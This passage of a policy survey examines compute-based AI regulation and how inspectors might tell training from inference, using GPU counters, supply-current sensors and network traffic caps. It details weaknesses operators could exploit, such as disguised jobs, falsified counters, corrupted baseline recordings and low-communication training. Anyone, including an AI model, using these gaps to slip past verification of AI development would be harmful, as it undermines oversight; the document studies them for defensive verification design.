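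How useful this would be to a developer depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each to match one attempt of the same length by a 300-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. By the 2N rule, each task then takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the small model and 6 × 10¹⁵ on the large one. The extra inference would equal the computation saved in training after about 170 million tasks. A service with a billion requests a day would reach that number in about four hours. Someone with a few thousand difficult questions, such as a group looking for software vulnerabilities, would save almost all the computation needed for the large training run.

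The example assumes that 1,000 attempts are enough, which is most plausible when a program can check the answers. Many tasks have no such check. The large model could also make 1,000 attempts, so extra inference does not necessarily close the gap between the two models. The objection is therefore stronger against treating a model below the threshold as safe than against giving extra scrutiny to a model above it.

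### Other criteria for covering a model or company

Adding inference to the training total would classify models by how much they are used. At a billion requests a day, each with 1,300 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter example would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 20 days of service, although the model had not changed.

The EU instead uses the threshold as a starting point. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results as evidence. The provider has the burden of proof, and safety measures are not grounds for exemption. Considering capabilities as well as training operations answers the objection in principle, because an evaluation can give the model as much reasoning time as a real user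 would. It also requires the Commission to find out about capable models that nobody has had to report.

Researchers have proposed going beyond counts of training operations. Ansari describes a scheme by Pacchiardi and colleagues that would classify models by their performance in four areas of cognition, and one by Watson that would give weight to several sources of capability, including inference. Pistillo and colleagues would keep computing thresholds but add evaluations and monitoring after release. Evaluations are a more direct measure of what regulators care about than a FLOP total is, but they come later, and their results depend on how much inference the tester allows.

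In California and New York, the strictest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In New York, this revenue test replaced a definition based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Accountants can audit revenue, and it does not depend on number formats or on how synthetic data is classified. But it is a poor measure of technical capacity. Z.ai, for example, spent nearly seven times its revenue on research computing in the first half of 2025. The test also cannot bring in a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however high its revenue.

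A law can use a training threshold to decide which models it covers and still impose duties that concern their use. Ansari says the European threshold and the revoked US one do not address inference, which is true in that they count only training operations. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York imposes a similar duty. In the EU, risk assessments continue for as long as the model is on the market.

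SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would directly limit the share of a developer's computing that goes to AI research and development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Enforcing the limit would require a legal distinction between research and serving. Generated answers and synthetic data would again be the hardest cases to classify.

### What rules for serving can attach to

Rules for inference tend to focus on the company that provides the service and the records it keeps, because a service handles millions of separate requests, while a training run has a beginning and an end. Ansari examined twenty possible mechanisms (six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement) and looked for them in the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

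Usage records are the most developed. All four companies record the tokens in each request and count cached input and hidden reasoning separately. A regulator that knew the number of active parameters could apply the 2N rule to these records to estimate operations, leaving out cached tokens. Token counts alone would be enough for some rules, such as a duty to report unusually heavy use.

Accounts connect this usage to a customer. The four companies identify account holders and can trace requests. Their checks vary, and Ansari distinguishes them from the full identity checks that banks perform. Companies may not keep the records long enough for an investigation. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it not to retain their data at all. Account rules can also help companies limit how fast a customer uses the service, restrict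 which region serves a request, and suspend access.

Companies that run models on rented chips would appear in a cloud provider's records instead. Ansari reports a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP would come after about 3.1 million B200-hours. A busy chat service would trigger it as easily as a training run, and a customer could avoid it by splitting the work among several providers.

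A rule could also apply to deployed capacity, the computing a company has available for serving. This is closer to the cluster test in the revoked US order, and an inspector could count chips without reading anyone's requests. But DeepSeek moved servers from serving to research at night, so a limit on serving capacity alone would require continuous records of what each server was doing. Energy per request is another possible measure, but none of the companies Ansari examined reports it, and the study rates it as speculative.

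Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but that does not make them ready for enforcement. Companies built most of them for billing, security or customer service, and a provider could supply false records. The other five include cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given output, which still need research. The ratings rest largely on one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

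Coverage depends heavily on who runs the model. Ansari concludes that the ratings hold only when the company serving the model cooperates and its users have low or medium technical ability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the service itself. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on private hardware leaves no account or usage record with a provider, and can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Safeguards on the provider's platform can survive fine-tuning, but they cover only people who still use that platform.

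## Tests of whether training can be told apart from inference

Some proposed international agreements would restrict the training of new AI models but allow people to keep using existing ones. To enforce such an agreement, inspectors would need to find out what a chip is doing without relying on its owner's word. Researchers have begun to test whether this is possible, mostly on machines with one to eight GPUs.

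### Why an agreement might restrict only training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. Current AI applications considered safe under the agreement would stay available. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft starts with limits on large training runs because they currently produce the most advanced models, and adds limits on research because better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

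*Article IV*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would exempt training runs below 10²² FLOP from oversight. Eight B200 GPUs running in BF16 at 40% utilisation would reach that total in 16 days. To enforce the rule fully, inspectors would have to recognise training on a single server as well as in a cluster of thousands.

A pause on AI training would be much more costly without a way to tell training from inference. David (in Somerville), a non-specialist, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty signed today would probably require data centres to shut down, because the verification tools are not ready.

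*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two tasks for inspectors. One is to confirm that chips only run permitted models, which would support a complete pause on training. The other is to confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the available effort into inference-only checks.

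### Candidate signals

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible it would be to tell training from inference using various signals. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the method is politically unworkable or technically very difficult.

| Signal | Possible difference | Rating | Time needed |
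|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic between servers | Training sends gradients, inference sends tokens | High | under 1 year |
| Power draw | Training often keeps chips busier | Medium | under 1 year |
| Chip utilisation | Training often does more arithmetic per second | Medium | under 1 year |
| Traffic within a server | Patterns depend on how the chips divide the work | Medium | under 1 year |
| Changes to weights in memory | Only training updates the weights | Medium | under 3 years |
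| Number of chips in one job | Large training runs use thousands for many days | Low | under 1 year |
| Number format | Training may use more bits | Low | under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart based their ratings on the assumption of political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings. Their low rating for number format is consistent with the experiments with 8-bit and 4-bit training.

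Watching for changes to the weights comes closest to the definition of training, but Scher and Thiergart do not know how inspectors would do it or how reliable it would be. Inference also writes constantly to memory, in the KV cache, so monitoring would require knowing which part of the memory holds the weights.

The number of chips in a job can help a cloud company with many unrelated customers tell training from inference. It is much less useful against a state, which may control every job in its data centres and can decide what counts as one job.

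MIRI staff wrote or supervised much of the research in this area, including these ratings and two of the main experiments, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

### A classifier that reads chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari built a program that identifies training from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide as standard. The readings cover how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. The program collects them once a second and does not read the code, weights or data. It has no measurable effect on the job, whereas an earlier method that used more detailed counters added at least 1,200% to the running time.

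The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 were idle periods or unrelated work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

For each 30-second window, the program computes 166 statistics, including the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. On runs not used to build it, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly labeled 3.06% of everything else as training. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. For ordinary jobs, the classifier was over 99% accurate even on a GPU model that was not in the data used to build it.

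The classifier can be much less reliable when jobs are deliberately disguised. It detected only 43 to 87% of the hardest disguised jobs when its training data did not include that kind of disguise.

Changes over time matter because a single measurement of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference and other non-training set-ups on an H100, choosing ones likely to be mistaken for training. About 35% had an arithmetic intensity within the range for training. Prefill was among the hardest to distinguish from training, as expected from the roofline calculations.

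The experiments were much smaller than the training runs an agreement would target. No test used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The tests also left out servers that handle many users at once, which is a serious gap because a commercial service with continuous batching could produce quite different readings from a simple inference test. All the GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the results may not apply to Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

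The method also assumes that nobody can falsify the counters, but software on the operator's own machine currently reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a usable system would need hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending them to the inspector, and allows only approved monitoring software to run. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's power readings with those of an outside meter. The two agreed fairly well for ordinary jobs, which supports the counters' accuracy but does not protect them from tampering.

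### Why a small error rate causes many false alarms

Suppose an inspector monitors 10,000 serving jobs and 10 prohibited training jobs, and the classifier judges each job once. At the published error rates it would raise

- 0.989 × 10 = about 10 correct alarms
- 0.0306 × 10,000 = 306 false alarms

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but training made up 62% of their runs. Training would presumably be rare under an agreement that prohibited it, and only about 3% of the alarms would then be correct.

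The next table keeps the detection rate at 98.9% and varies the rate of false positives.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The published error rates are for 30-second windows, so they do not show how well the classifier would judge whole jobs. Watching each job for longer might eliminate many of the false alarms. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarms from 306 to about 0.3 and still catch 97% of the training. But errors are probably not independent, because a serving job that looks like training in one window may look like it all day.

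An inspector can also make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more training. The right balance depends on what inspectors do after an alarm. 300 false alarms may be tolerable if each leads to a quick look at the operator's records, but operators are unlikely to accept that many if inspectors have to examine secret code each time.

Correctly detecting training may not reveal a violation, because the classifier detects training of any size, including small experiments that an agreement permits. To apply a FLOP threshold, an inspector would also have to work out which jobs contributed to the same model and add up their operations.

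### Does training need three times the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use gives inspectors a lasting advantage. They say that training needs three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator cannot remove this difference without giving up the weight updates. The ratio comes from the 6N and 2N rules, and it holds for energy only if energy is proportional to the number of operations.

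Records from real systems do not support that assumption for decode. The table shows GPU time per token, in milliseconds. The DeepSeek figures come from the company's pretraining run and public service. The Llama figures are calculated from throughput numbers that Scher and Thiergart took from Meta's results, for 128 GPUs in training and 16 in inference.

| Model | Pretraining | Prefill | Decode |
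|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 3.2 | 16 |

If the GPUs drew the same power in every job, a training token would take 2.6 times as much energy as a prefill token for DeepSeek and 1.9 times as much for Llama. It would take only 1.2 times as much energy as a decode token for DeepSeek, and less than half as much for Llama, because Llama's decode was slower than its training.

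GPUs probably draw less power during decoding than during training, but the difference would have to be very large for the claim to hold. If training GPUs drew their full 700 watts, those decoding Llama would have to average about 88 watts for the ratio to reach three, which is close to the 69 watts an idle H100 draws. A busy service with larger batches would decode Llama more efficiently than Meta's test did, which would bring the ratio closer to three. The ratio therefore depends on how the operator runs the service.

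Even where training uses three times as much energy per token, a training GPU mostly processes fewer tokens per second at a similar power, so a meter would not show three times the power. An inspector would need a token count to find the energy per token, and none of the nine counters provides one.

This does not affect the accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari measured, because their classifier relies on patterns in the readings, not on energy per token. But it weakens their argument that energy will still reveal training if operators learn to hide the other signs.

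### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Inspectors could measure a chip from outside instead of trusting the counters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a current sensor on the power supply of one H200 GPU and took about 200,000 readings a second. The operator's software cannot access such a sensor.

Kimpson's monitor does not need examples of training. It learns from a recording of the operator's declared work, in this case prefill, decode and idling, and flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach, rating its feasibility as high and estimating that it would take under two years to develop. They noted that inspectors would need temporary access to the operator's code to confirm that the recording showed the declared work.

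The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to conceal. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson reports that an earlier study by Gargiulo and Kulp, which used labelled examples of training, reached 97% accuracy by measuring a GPU's current.

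One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the same rate held across 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test also used a single GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models in commercial use.

The result depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the GPU was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would need a new recording whenever the operator introduced a new type of work. A company that often changes its models and software would need many visits from inspectors.

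### The traffic gap between copies of a model

Network traffic could be a simpler way to tell training from inference, because copies of a model have to combine their gradients during training but do not need to communicate with each other during inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the size of this gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A full set of gradients in BF16 takes up 1.34 terabytes. Each copy has to send one set and receive another. If an update takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

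2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds = about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they assume a rack of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second, with two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They round these figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, a ratio of about 100,000. Scher and Thiergart found a larger ratio for Llama 3.1 405B, using groups of 128 GPUs. Sending gradients would take 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while sending tokens would take only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

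An agreement could use this gap by dividing a data centre into pods, with fast links between the chips in each pod but a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches and monitor them with cameras, without needing to see the models. Capping the connection speed would also make large training runs impractical, whereas a classifier would only detect them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second for each pod of 128 GPUs. Sending one set of Llama's gradients would then take about 75 days instead of a few seconds. Loading the model onto the pod would take just as long, so the cap would need exceptions, such as a brief period of fast access every 48 hours.

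The estimates for inference assume that only tokens cross the boundary, but services that run prefill and decode on separate servers also send KV caches. At 125 kilobytes per second, the cache for a 1,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter example model would take about 44 minutes to send. Prefill and decode would therefore have to share a pod, and some operators would have to reorganise their services.

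### The July 2026 network experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by an ordinary Ethernet link. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both servers. They also ran services that produced text, images and video.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
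| Text service | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image service | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video service | below 1 megabyte per second |

All inference traffic stayed below 1 megabyte per second once the models had loaded. Ordinary training generated at least 2,000 times as much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this set-up and an alert when total traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour.

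That limit would not suit a large commercial service. The image service handled only one request every two seconds, and its traffic would grow with the number of requests. Even for text, Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for a 72-GPU rack. Regulators would have to set the limit based on pod size and type of service.

They describe the method as cheap and simple. A few weeks of engineering would be enough to install basic monitoring software, and the reports reveal how much data moves but not what it contains. They also list several weaknesses:

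- The operator runs the monitoring software and could easily falsify its reports.
- The monitor covers only the main network connections and takes a reading every 15 seconds, which is too slow to show individual gradient exchanges.
- Chips might communicate through channels that the limit does not cover.
- The limit cannot show which model a pod is running.
- Each data centre would need a version suited to its own network.
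- Training that fits inside one pod does not cross the boundary at all.

The last weakness determines which FLOP thresholds the method could enforce. A rack of 72 GPUs with the B200's BF16 speed and 40% utilisation would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's exemption threshold, in about 43 hours, so limiting traffic between racks would not enforce that threshold. The same rack would need about 49 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Limits on traffic between pods are therefore much better at preventing the largest training runs than at preventing all training.

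The experiment was also far from realistic in other ways. Four GPUs cannot reproduce the traffic of a cluster with thousands, and the links inside these servers were about 20 times slower than those in a typical A100 training cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test experimental research jobs, non-AI work or services that reuse stored KV caches. They call for tests on newer hardware and for other researchers to try to defeat the method.

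### Training that looks more like inference

In low-communication training, copies of a model train separately for longer and exchange updates less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that this cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

Better methods could narrow the gap further. Scher and Thiergart guess that published techniques might together reduce gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, though this estimate combines results from different and much smaller experiments. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would leave about 13 megabytes per second, still 150 times the traffic from tokens. They chose their cap of 125 kilobytes per second to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, but a limit that works now might need to change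 as methods improve. Training only a small share of a model's weights also produces less traffic, and neither pair of researchers has worked out whether a limit would prevent such training from producing dangerous models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from inference, because generating answers could take half or more of its chip time and involves no exchange of gradients. A classifier that correctly labelled this work as inference would still miss a large part of the training. Synthetic data causes the same difficulty, and Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating it came to dominate the cost of training, traffic limits might do little to slow training.

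A limit would still affect reinforcement learning somewhat, because the generating chips periodically need updated weights. At 1 megabyte per second, sending all of DeepSeek-R1's weights in FP8 would take almost eight days. The rules for loading models would therefore have to specify how often an operator could load new weights and who would check them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a trusted server that confirms a model is permitted before passing it to the pod.

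### Designs that nobody has tested yet

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) proposes a more complete version of the pod system. It would cap each pod's outside traffic, assign users' requests to pods at random, and prevent pods from communicating directly with one another. Each pod would have only enough memory to serve current models, so it could not train a model ten times larger.

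The company estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. An AI system produced the analysis behind this figure, and the company says it has not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. The estimate applies only to models larger than today's, and the company expects weaker protection against training smaller ones.

Lucid Computing proposes a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, which is 125 times the limit in the July experiment. Lucid estimates that a busy rack could need 5 to 6 megabytes per second for text and 30 to 60 for requests with many images. A looser cap would make ordinary services easier to run, but it would also slow training less. Raising the cap to 10 gigabits per second would reduce the estimated slowdown from 350-fold to 35-fold.

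The design would also restrict legitimate work. AI agents could no longer search the web or run code from inside a pod, so other machines would have to do this for them and send the results back as new requests. Lucid Computing thinks developers could adapt their services with modest changes, but it has not fully analysed the effects.

### Checking records as well as signals

Inspectors can also use evidence other than a chip's physical behaviour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers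 until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

Companies could also keep records of what their chips do and let auditors check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports that divide a company's computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Unlike power readings or network traffic, records can state why a model generated an answer. An auditor could then count the generation in reinforcement learning as research, even though it looks like serving customers.

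Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts research on AI capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They argue that basic records would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to misclassify their work. They estimate that auditors could use additional checks to limit the error to about 6% of computing.
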